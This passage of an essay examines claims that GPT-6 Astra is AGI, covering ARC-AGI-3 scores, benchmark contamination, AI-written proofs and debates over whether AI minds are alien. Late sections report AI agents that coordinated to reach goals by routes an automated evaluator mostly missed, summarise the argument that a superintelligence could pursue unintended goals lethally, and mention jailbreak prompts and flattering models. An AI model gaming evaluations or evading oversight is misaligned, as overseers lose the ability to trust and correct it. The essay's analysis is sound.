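OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Siegler reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, test or threshold. According to Huxiu's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), Huang had already said in March that he thought AGI had been reached, so his standard can't depend on anything Astra added. Both men also have a commercial interest in the claim.

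Their colleagues and critics were less sure. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that within about ten days of Brockman's announcement, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was 80 per cent of the way there. Altman expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. He may well be right, but if AI is a strange intelligence, it could fail at such things and still have great general ability.

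The consultancy Forrester did have a written definition, published in August 2025. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* looks for the ability to learn new skills, work with others and build tools, and concludes that Astra has reached the lowest of four stages. But Forrester describes systems at that stage as working effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Such a system is neither very autonomous nor very general, so this finding gives Brockman and Huang little support.

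More usefully, AGI Society compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed over several decades. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a system can create something its designers can't explain. Other tests involve robots. In the Coffee Test, for instance, a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. AGI Society found no generally accepted test of AGI. It also warned against adding together what different systems can do. For example, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

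### Games without instructions

The best evidence for Astra's generality came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that François Chollet and his colleagues designed to test how efficiently a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games use basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry, but no words, numbers or familiar pictures.

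Each game has several levels. The first level is easy and lets the player work out what the controls do, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Only 25 of the games are public. The designers made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practising on the public games would help as little as possible.

A system gets a high score only if it solves the levels without much trial and error. Up to a cap slightly above human performance, the formula for each level is

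$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions a person needed}}{\text{actions the AI needed}}\right)^2$$

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1 per cent. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for 1/15 of the total, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the fifth. An AI that matched people on the first three levels and failed the others would score 40 per cent. An AI that finished all five levels but took twice as many actions as people did would score only 25 per cent.

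The ARC Prize Foundation says humans can solve "100%" of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level, so the figure doesn't mean a typical person would solve them all. The human action counts come only from people who completed the level, which makes them a somewhat higher standard than the average player's performance.

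In March 2026, a month after the *Nature* article, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation wrote that machines that could adapt very efficiently and so produce paradigm-shifting innovation were still "well outside our reach". Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one setup and 99.9 per cent with another.

### Why Astra got two scores

The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. A model produces hidden reasoning before it gives a visible reply. The standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, discards that reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model chose to write down. The other setup uses features that OpenAI built for its models to preserve the hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long.

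ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's setup, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning switched off, so its memory of the game seems to have mattered much more than how long it reasoned about each move.

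TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard setup. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 per cent and the 62.7 per cent that Astra scored in the same setup. That is still an enormous improvement, and the setup can't explain it.

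TNW's title gives the setup too much credit, though. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings only tripled GPT-5.6's low scores in July. The settings contain no advice about the games, and any developer can use them. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the higher score seems fairer for comparing AI with people, but the standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent with OpenAI's setup, but Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2 per cent to Astra's 70.3.

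Astra's results also disproved the designers' prediction that AI would need far more trial and error than people, even on games it eventually solved. With OpenAI's setup at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed, and on average about half as many. In its notes, it invented a compact shorthand for the objects, the rules and its plans. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models, which poses a problem for LeCun's view, although a world of coloured squares that changes only when the player acts is much simpler than a kitchen.

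The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while human players received about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one they finished.

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it points out that every game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of life. Its definition of AGI requires a system to be able to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and a twenty-minute game covers very few of those skills. The next version, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can invent ideas and not only apply them.

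ARC Prize had also written after its 2025 contest that AGI still needed new ideas. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that suggests how far existing ideas can go. It used a freely available model, compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access, and scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard. Its agents tested guesses about each game and saved confirmed rules in files. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single one. But Frieder designed the system for this contest, so its score is better evidence of good engineering than of general intelligence.

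### Tests that models have seen before

High scores can also mislead if a model saw the questions during training. SWE-bench Verified, for example, was a standard measure of programming ability that gave models real software problems from public projects and ran tests on their fixes. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which can lower them.

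Keeping questions secret doesn't fully solve this. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the earlier versions of Chollet's test, the puzzles are grids of numbers that stand for colours. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct colours, but the testers hadn't told the model what the numbers stood for or which test it was taking. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that similar puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. A company can train a model on millions of generated lookalike puzzles, and the model will then do well on secret questions without having to work out much that is new.

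Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI did something similar with lookalike games before releasing Astra. The foundation made the private games unlike the public ones so that this would help less. But a score on any fixed kind of test is easier to interpret before companies know the test matters.

### Proofs that nobody had written

A proof of an open problem largely avoids this difficulty, because the model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had. But a problem thought to be open may already have been solved. Huxiu reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems. The mathematician who maintained the list of problems replied that the model had only found solutions already in the literature, and OpenAI withdrew the claim. On August 1, 2026, the company announced solutions to ten other problems, one of them open since 1999, and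 this time published 249 pages of mathematics along with proofs that a computer could check line by line.

The results in the following months were much bigger. In October OpenAI's AI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

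djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) tried to measure how unusual this was. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. The previous record was four in a whole year, so the pace was sixteen times as high. People sometimes suggest that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through many cases. Among the top 300 problems, though, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

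Checking a proof can rule out mistakes in its reasoning, but the proof may still depend on earlier work. The five experts who examined the Yang–Mills proof accepted it, but in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) they objected that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work it builds on. Human mathematicians also build on each other's work, so their objection is more about credit than ability.

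LeCun's calculation about errors can't be right for systems that produce such proofs. These proofs have enormous numbers of steps, and the checker would reject a proof if a single step were wrong. The calculation wrongly assumes that nothing ever brings a model back on course. A model can notice its own mistake, or it can try again after the checker rejects a step.

Marcus can claim some credit here, since a proof checker is the kind of rule-following program he wanted to combine with neural networks. Sutton and Silver can claim more, because they expected new theorems to come from systems that learned by trying things and finding out whether they worked, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers trains systems this way. But these systems started as language models trained on human writing, which Sutton regarded as the wrong foundation.

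The ARC Prize Foundation thinks today's models can automate a subject if they have enough knowledge of it and exact feedback on whether their answers are correct. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well, which would explain why AI has done so well at it. If the foundation is right, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be weak evidence of how AI would do at work where nobody can check an answer so precisely.

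### Ordinary work

Epoch AI tested this by giving six recent models tasks from its own research work and grading the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it found that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

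In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A proof checker couldn't have fixed these mistakes. Asking the models to check themselves wouldn't have helped much either, because they preferred their own work to better work by people.

This is one organisation's work, and its employees are specialists. The study is evidence against the idea that AI can already replace experts at desk work, but it doesn't show that AI is below the human median, because most adults would also fail to meet the organisation's standard. Huxiu reports that an AI running a small shop in San Francisco as an experiment lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months, fell behind on the rent and granted time off without judging whether it should.

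METR's measurements also support Marcus's worry about reliability. METR times skilled people on many tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Huxiu reports 12 hours for Astra, but the length drops to 70 minutes if the model has to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

Suppose that mistakes accumulated at a steady rate, as in LeCun's calculation. A model that succeeded half the time on 12-hour tasks would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of

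$$12 \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 3.9 \text{ hours}$$

The actual figure is less than a third of that. So Astra fails at short tasks more often than a steady rate of mistakes would predict, given how well it does at long ones. Something other than length makes some tasks hard for it, so an employer can't assume that it will do a task reliably just because the task is short.

Models have become better at admitting ignorance, but unevenly. TNW reports that in a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra guessed on 51 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of saying that it didn't know. This hallucination rate was 92 per cent for its predecessor. In October the same firm measured a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Language models can therefore be made to guess rarely, contrary to what some of Marcus's arguments suggest,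 but some of the most capable ones still guess often.

### Ten tasks for settling the argument

In late 2024 Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would manage at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They agreed that eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. AI would have to:

1. follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
2. do the same for a new novel
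3. write biographies without inventing facts
4. learn almost any new video game within hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. turn any written mathematical proof into a form a computer can check

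ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for the claim about video games, though its games are far simpler than most commercial ones. The recent mathematics supports the claim about proofs and arguably the one about discoveries, depending on how much human help the bet allows. Writing biographies, legal briefs and code depends on reliability, which METR and Artificial Analysis found to be uneven.

Forrester's complaint that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence is fair, because hardly anyone could do any of the last five. A system that passed eight of the ten would have to do at least three of those, so passing would be strong evidence of AGI. But nearly all people would fail, so a system's failure would be only weak evidence against it.

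### Which predictions have held

The claim that text can't teach a model simple facts about objects was wrong, and so was the claim that errors must ruin long answers. The ARC Prize Foundation was wrong to expect that AI would need more trial and error than people in unfamiliar games. The claim that AI was "hitting a wall" was also wrong, if it meant that progress was about to stop.

Marcus's view that larger models alone wouldn't make AI reliable has held up better, as has Sutton's complaint that language models don't keep learning. Astra can learn a game in an afternoon, but as Forrester points out, it loses what it learned when the run ends. A model can save notes in files, but it is then like a new employee who has to reread a notebook every morning and never becomes very good at the job.

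It is harder to decide whether AI needed new ideas, because present methods keep changing. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, models with only pretraining still do poorly on its first test, from 2019, and the breakthrough came when models learned to reason at length before answering. Critics who said in 2022 that pretraining wouldn't be enough can count this as one of the new ideas they said were needed. People who trusted in scaling can also rightly answer that it was a fairly natural extension of language models. A forecast that "present methods" will fail is only worth arguing about if the forecaster specifies which methods are included.

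Much of the quarrel over Astra, by contrast, is about definitions.

| What AGI has to do | Whether the best AI of late 2026 does it |
|---|---|
| Show broad and fairly deep ability, as the *Nature* authors require | Yes |
| Learn any skill as efficiently as a person, as ARC Prize requires | In short games, but not in a job that takes months to learn |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires | No |
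| Do nearly all desk work as well as an expert, as METR requires | No |

Chen and his colleagues could accept all of Epoch AI's results and still say that AGI is here, while Walsh could accept every proof and still deny it. But a company could test whether a model learns on the job by giving it ordinary office work for six months and seeing whether it improves as a new employee does or keeps making the mistakes of its first week. LeCun and Sutton expect that today's language models would keep making them, and no definition of AGI can settle whether they are right.

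## The view that AI is an alien kind of mind

People who agree about what today's models can do may still disagree about what kind of mind, if any, the models have. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, proposed in 2014 that people think of AIs as "artificial aliens", and he saw their different way of thinking as the best reason to build them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested in his 2024 book *Nexus* that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence", because the systems depend less and less on human designs. One of his examples is a move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

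Others use the word "alien" more cautiously. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people work with AI, says this is easiest if they think of it as "like an alien person rather than a human-built machine", though he calls the analogy imperfect (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) writes that we now swim in "an ocean of alien intelligences", but he expects a recognisably psychological science to make sense of them.

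### A small corner of a large space

The most general argument concerns all the minds that could exist, which the philosopher Aaron Sloman called "the space of possible minds" in a 1984 paper on its structure. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in it the minds that evolved on Earth, any that evolved elsewhere, any that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build.

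In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the idea of a space of possible minds to argue against generalising from people. Humans all have the same basic brain design, since members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ too much, so they would occupy a tiny dot in that space. He compared asking what AIs will do to asking what everything that isn't a duck will do, because "AI" covers an enormous area of the space.

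He also put a number on the variety. If a complete description of a mind takes at most a trillion bits, there are roughly

$$2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

possible descriptions, because each extra bit doubles the number. A claim that *all* minds do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that *some* mind does it has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concluded that people shouldn't predict what an AI will do by imagining themselves in its place.

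On his blog, The Technium, Kelly also predicts "millions and billions of types of minds". He contrasts this with the view that there is only one kind of computation and so, in a sense, one universal intelligence.

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) goes further than Yudkowsky's number. He treats every mind as software and proves that there are infinitely many. But two programs count as different even if they differ only in one stored number, so counting programs is a poor way to measure how varied minds are.

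The size of the space of possible minds is also weak evidence about which minds people will build. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, but almost every book in a library makes sense because writers don't choose letters at random, and developers don't choose minds at random either. The AI researcher Nora Belrose objects to calling the space of minds enormous, arguing that any way of measuring it is arbitrary. She suggests that systems trained on similar data might arrive at similar concepts and values, much as unrelated animals have evolved similar bodies.

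Yudkowsky's argument shows that an AI needn't share a trait just because every mind we know has it. Whether the AIs people build have that trait depends on how they build them.

### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, bases his case on how developers make language models. He called them ghosts rather than animals in an essay that Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* dates to October 1, 2025. In an interview that month, which Willison quotes, he said that brains "just came from a very different process". His November essay, *The space of minds*, compares the pressures that shaped brains and language models.

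| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Main pressure | Surviving and reproducing in a dangerous world | Predicting human text |
| Other pressures | Dealing with allies, rivals and offspring | Earning rewards on set tasks and approval from users |
| Cost of failure | Often death | A lower score |
| In use | Keeps learning | Starts from fixed weights each time |

Karpathy thinks these pressures explain why animals and models differ in character. Animals have strong drives such as fear, anger and the desire for status. Models can imitate almost any kind of writer, tend to guess what a task will reward, and flatter their users. He also thinks the pressures explain why models' abilities are so uneven. An animal has to be reasonably good at everything its life demands in order to survive, but a model can remain in use even if it can't count the r's in "strawberry".

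The last point is too strong, because evolution left people with uneven abilities too. They are good at recognising faces but bad at multiplying large numbers in their heads. People also learn to flatter for much the same reason, because it pleases those who can reward them. But a flatterer that had no need to eat or sleep, and nothing to fear, would be unlike any human one.

Karpathy calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but he admits that their training on human writing makes the contrast less clear. lnebres, in *speaking with ghosts*, quotes him as saying that developers might gradually make the models more like animals, or that the two might stay permanently different, like planes and birds. Planes have a different history from birds and don't flap their wings, but both need lift. So a different origin is a reason to look for differences in how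 a mind works, but it doesn't tell us what those differences are.

### Why people have to simplify

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, traces one such difference to how slowly people communicate. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines an intelligence's "embodiment factor" as

$$\text{embodiment factor} = \frac{\text{computing power}}{\text{rate of communication}}$$

He assumes a person's brain does the equivalent of about $10^{18}$ operations a second and estimates that people communicate at about 100 bits a second, which gives a factor of $10^{16}$. A desktop computer does about $10^{10}$ operations a second and can send about $10^9$ bits, so its factor is only 10.

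Course notes by Lawrence, in *R255*, turn the ratio into a length of time. A speaker gets through about 160 words a minute, and at 12 bits a word this is roughly 2,000 bits. He uses a higher estimate for the brain here, 16 billion billion calculations a second. If reporting each calculation took one bit, telling someone everything the brain had done in one second would take

$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{19}}{2{,}000} = 8 \times 10^{15} \text{ minutes} \approx 15 \text{ billion years}$$

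which is longer than the age of the universe. A typical computer could do the same in a couple of minutes.

Lawrence argues that because people can tell each other so little, they have to carry models of one another to fill the gaps. He retells a scene from the playwright Beau Willimon, in which a man comes home to find his partner, whose mother has been seriously ill, sitting silently on the sofa. He goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle she bursts into tears, because she realises that he knows. The sound of the kettle can convey this only because they already understand each other so well.

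Computers face no such shortage, so Lawrence thinks they have a different kind of intelligence that can't understand people as deeply as people understand each other. By the same reasoning, a machine might not need the abstract ideas that people use to save words.

The conclusion doesn't depend on his exact figure for the brain. With Cotra's estimate of $10^{15}$ operations a second, the human factor would still be $10^{13}$. It depends much more on which machine he compares with a person. Suppose a language model uses 100 billion weights, with two operations for each, to produce one piece of text, and chooses each piece from a list of 100,000. One choice carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits, so its factor is at least

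$$\frac{2 \times 10^{11}}{17} \approx 10^{10}$$

That is a billion times the desktop computer's factor and much closer, in powers of ten, to the human one. The model also learned from text that people had already compressed to fit their own slow communication, so it could pick up their abstractions without having to invent them.

Lawrence gave a famous six-word story, "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", as an example of something a computer couldn't understand. Chatbots can now explain what it implies, although a good explanation doesn't prove that they understand it as a bereaved parent would. His argument is more convincing for systems that never use language, such as a program that analyses billions of clicks to decide which posts to show someone.

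### Concepts that nobody taught

If Lerchner's "abstraction barrier" hypothesis is right, language models may be less alien than they look. As Genewein and colleagues explain, he argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because something has to experience the physical world to connect it with symbols. People worked out concepts such as force and causality over thousands of years of observing and testing. A language model gets them ready-made from human writing, so its rapidly rising test scores may mostly reflect mastery of what people have already worked out.

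Such a model would use human concepts despite its alien origin. A system that got past the barrier would form its own concepts, possibly ones no person has ever had, so it might also be more alien.

AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing itself, is a small-scale version of such a system. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for concepts, which they defined as patterns that distinguish positions where an idea applies from those where it doesn't. They kept a concept only if another neural network could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

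Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set.

This is good evidence that a machine can form useful ideas that human experts don't already have. It is weaker evidence about how well people can learn such ideas, because the study had only four players and some of their improvement could have come from practice. The method also couldn't show how alien AlphaZero's strangest concepts are, because Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that they could teach.

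Human players also come up with ideas that older players find bizarre. In the 1920s, a new school of masters let their opponents occupy the centre of the board with pawns and then attacked it from a distance, and other players learned to do the same. A concept can therefore be new to everyone without being alien in any deeper sense.

AlphaZero's success counts against Lerchner's claim that only something with experience can discover new concepts, unless AlphaZero has experiences. He could fairly reply that chess comes already divided into pieces, squares and legal moves, whereas the physical world doesn't. A stronger test would be whether a system could find new scientific concepts in raw measurements.

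### How Claude added 36 and 59

Some of the best evidence about how language models work internally comes from a March 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They built a version of the model with some parts replaced by units that were easier to interpret, mapped how these units influenced one another, and tested the map by changing the original model's internal activity.

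The model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated the total at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits and found that a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 must end in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers suggested that Claude had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

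Both of these alien-looking findings have parallels in people. In 1991 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who could no longer reliably work out 2 + 2, yet could tell at once that 9 was wrong. Human brains also seem to have a rough sense of quantity that is partly separate from exact arithmetic. Claude's way of combining an estimate with a last digit is unusual, and schools don't teach it as the normal way to add.

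People also misreport how they think. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most failed to notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

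So a false but plausible explanation isn't a sign of an alien mind. But someone who carries the 1 in a sum usually knows it, while Claude's account was wrong even about this. The experiment tested an older model that answered without writing out its reasoning. A model that writes out its working and then uses it may describe its method more accurately.

### Errors that follow the probability of words

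In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted a different kind of oddity, in which a model makes more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if the task is no harder. They expected this because pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text.

They tested this with a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message is. GPT-4 succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely one. It was also much better at a shift of 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than at a shift of 12.

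McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy at decoding still fell from 92 per cent for the most likely sentences to 47 per cent for the least likely. It also produced more reasoning for the unlikely ones. A current model that can run code could avoid the problem by writing a short program, so the effect is now better evidence of how models work than of limits on what they can do.

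Expectations mislead people too. Jonathan Evans and colleagues found in 1983 that people accepted logically invalid arguments 71 per cent of the time when the conclusion was believable, but only 10 per cent of the time when it wasn't. The models differ from people in where the effect appears. A person decoding a message by hand might guess a familiar word too early, but wouldn't find a shift of 12 much harder than a shift of 13.

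This is the uneven profile that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence, and Kelly would expect something like it in any mind. His working principle in The Technium is that "trade offs rule", so a mind that gains in one respect loses in another. The cipher results don't fit this principle well, because o1 decoded both likely and unlikely sentences better than GPT-4 did. At least within this task, getting better at one didn't mean getting worse at the other.

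### Goals that training doesn't specify

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more worried about alien goals than alien methods. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can't simply choose an AI's goals.

They compare training with natural selection. Our ancestors did better if they ate energy-rich food, and they evolved a liking for sweetness, which was a good sign of energy in the food around them. People later invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only that evolution had favoured energy-rich food could hardly have predicted that people would make and enjoy sucralose.

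Training also selects for behaviour, adjusting a model's weights until it acts as the developers want on the training tasks. Several goals could produce those actions. The model's goal might be to help people, to get high scores, or to satisfy whoever is watching, and the training results may not show which. These goals lead to different actions only when the AI has options it didn't have before. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have many such options and to use them for purposes nobody intended, killing everyone as a side effect.

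Their own comparison implies that having unintended goals is human. People also exploit badly chosen targets. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission because managers had set them unrealistic sales quotas. Genewein and colleagues describe recent incidents in which groups of AI agents that couldn't reach a goal in the expected way coordinated to find other ways, including some that the automated evaluator mostly couldn't detect. These incidents support the claim that training and testing can miss what developers care about, but the agents' behaviour resembles that of the bank's employees.

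The comparison with evolution is good evidence that training doesn't guarantee that an AI will have the intended goal, but weaker evidence about how far from that goal it would end up. No one examined and corrected human motives as they evolved, whereas developers can test a model and retrain it, although they can correct only the problems they find. And although many people use contraception, many also want children and love them, so human desires haven't drifted completely away from what evolution favoured.

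Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that current models behave in alien ways when given very unusual prompts, such as strings of apparent gibberish that make a chatbot ignore its rules. But attackers find these prompts by searching for whatever makes a model fail, so the failures matter for security but are little evidence of what the same model would want in an ordinary situation it hadn't seen before.

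### The octopus, the bear and the chatbot

In an article for Big Think, the writer Shai Tubali reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth considers the octopus our kin, in a way AI may never be. Yet Seth has also written that the octopus's mind is as close to an alien's as we are likely to meet on Earth. Octopuses can detect light with their skin, and each arm behaves almost like a separate animal, so if an octopus is conscious, its experience may have no single centre.

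The kinship between humans and octopuses comes from being alive. Both have to keep their bodies going, and time passes for them whatever they are thinking about. Seth points out that an algorithm can get stuck in a loop forever, while a person who can't decide what to do eventually gets thirsty. He suggests that this pressure to act may help living things with the frame problem, because acting changes the situation so they no longer stay stuck. But a programmer can stop a loop with a timer, and Seth accepts that engineers could make AI operate in continuous time.

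Seth's larger claim, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), is that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Tubali reports Seth's suggestion that every conscious experience may rest on a basic feeling of being alive, though Seth says he has "no idea whether this hypothesis holds or not". If it does hold, today's AI has no experiences at all, alien or human-like. Seth still thinks that an AI with a body, trained by interacting with the world, might truly understand things without being conscious.

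The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more open to the possibility that AI is conscious. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), he recalls wanting to ask GPT-3, "what are you?" during an early encounter with it. He rejects both treating such a system as a person and dismissing it as "just" software or statistics, because neither answers the question. He wants people to approach AI with curiosity and care, as the film-maker Craig Foster did when he befriended a wild octopus.

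Carlsmith also gives Timothy Treadwell as an example of what can go wrong. Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and often spoke of his love for them. In 2003, one killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site said Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith thinks AI reverses the problem, since AIs "will be wearing human costumes". Developers train them to seem human, and an AI might also have reasons to seem more human than it is.

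Unlike a bear, a chatbot can be trained to act like a friend and talk about feelings. A chatbot that says it is lonely would probably have learned to say so from people's writing whether or not it feels anything, so its words are poor evidence of how alien its experience is.

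## The view that AI is a human-like kind of mind

Some readers of Carlsmith's essay replied that AI is "not alien at all", because developers train it on what people have thought and written. If they are right, AI's likeness to us is more than superficial. Others expect AI to resemble us because minds facing similar problems tend to find similar solutions.

### What a model picks up from human writing

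Working out who wrote a text makes it easier to predict. Suppose a nurse and a patient's angry son are arguing on an online forum. The next sentence depends on which of them is writing, what that person knows and whether the last reply was an insult. Training favours a model that tracks these things, because it predicts better than one that uses only how common each word is. Such a model needs something like the human concepts of anger, insult and apology, and it can learn human mistakes in the same way.

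A model may be able to learn a lot about human thought from text, much as a program can learn a lot about the layout of streets from photographs. Writing only expresses thought, though, and people never write down most of what they think. How much a model can recover from text probably varies by subject.

Research on colour offers some support for this view. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, with similar colours close together. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues reproduced this result and also got roughly the same arrangement from photographs, by recording which colours tend to appear near each other.

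Models can inherit biases too. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models, like the people in Evans's experiments, accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable. But later models don't always show the same biases as earlier ones. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave models puzzles such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? GPT-3 often answered 10 cents, as many people do. The ChatGPT models of 2023 mostly gave the correct answer, 5 cents.

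*Shared Minds* (Tremblay, Marois and colleagues, 2026) draws on 363 articles to argue that human and artificial minds are very much alike. Both rely on statistics, association and approximation, and both have biases, distorted memories and trouble explaining their decisions. The paper is right that people who dismiss AI as a mere pattern matcher often compare it with an idealised human. But a weather forecast also relies on statistics and approximation, so a likeness this general doesn't show that AI thinks much as we do. The paper also acknowledges differences in embodiment, intentions and experience.

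### The assistant as a character

A pretrained model can imitate almost any writer or fictional character, and further training makes it usually imitate one character, the helpful assistant. In early 2026, Anthropic researchers argued that this "persona selection" explains much of why AI assistants act like people.

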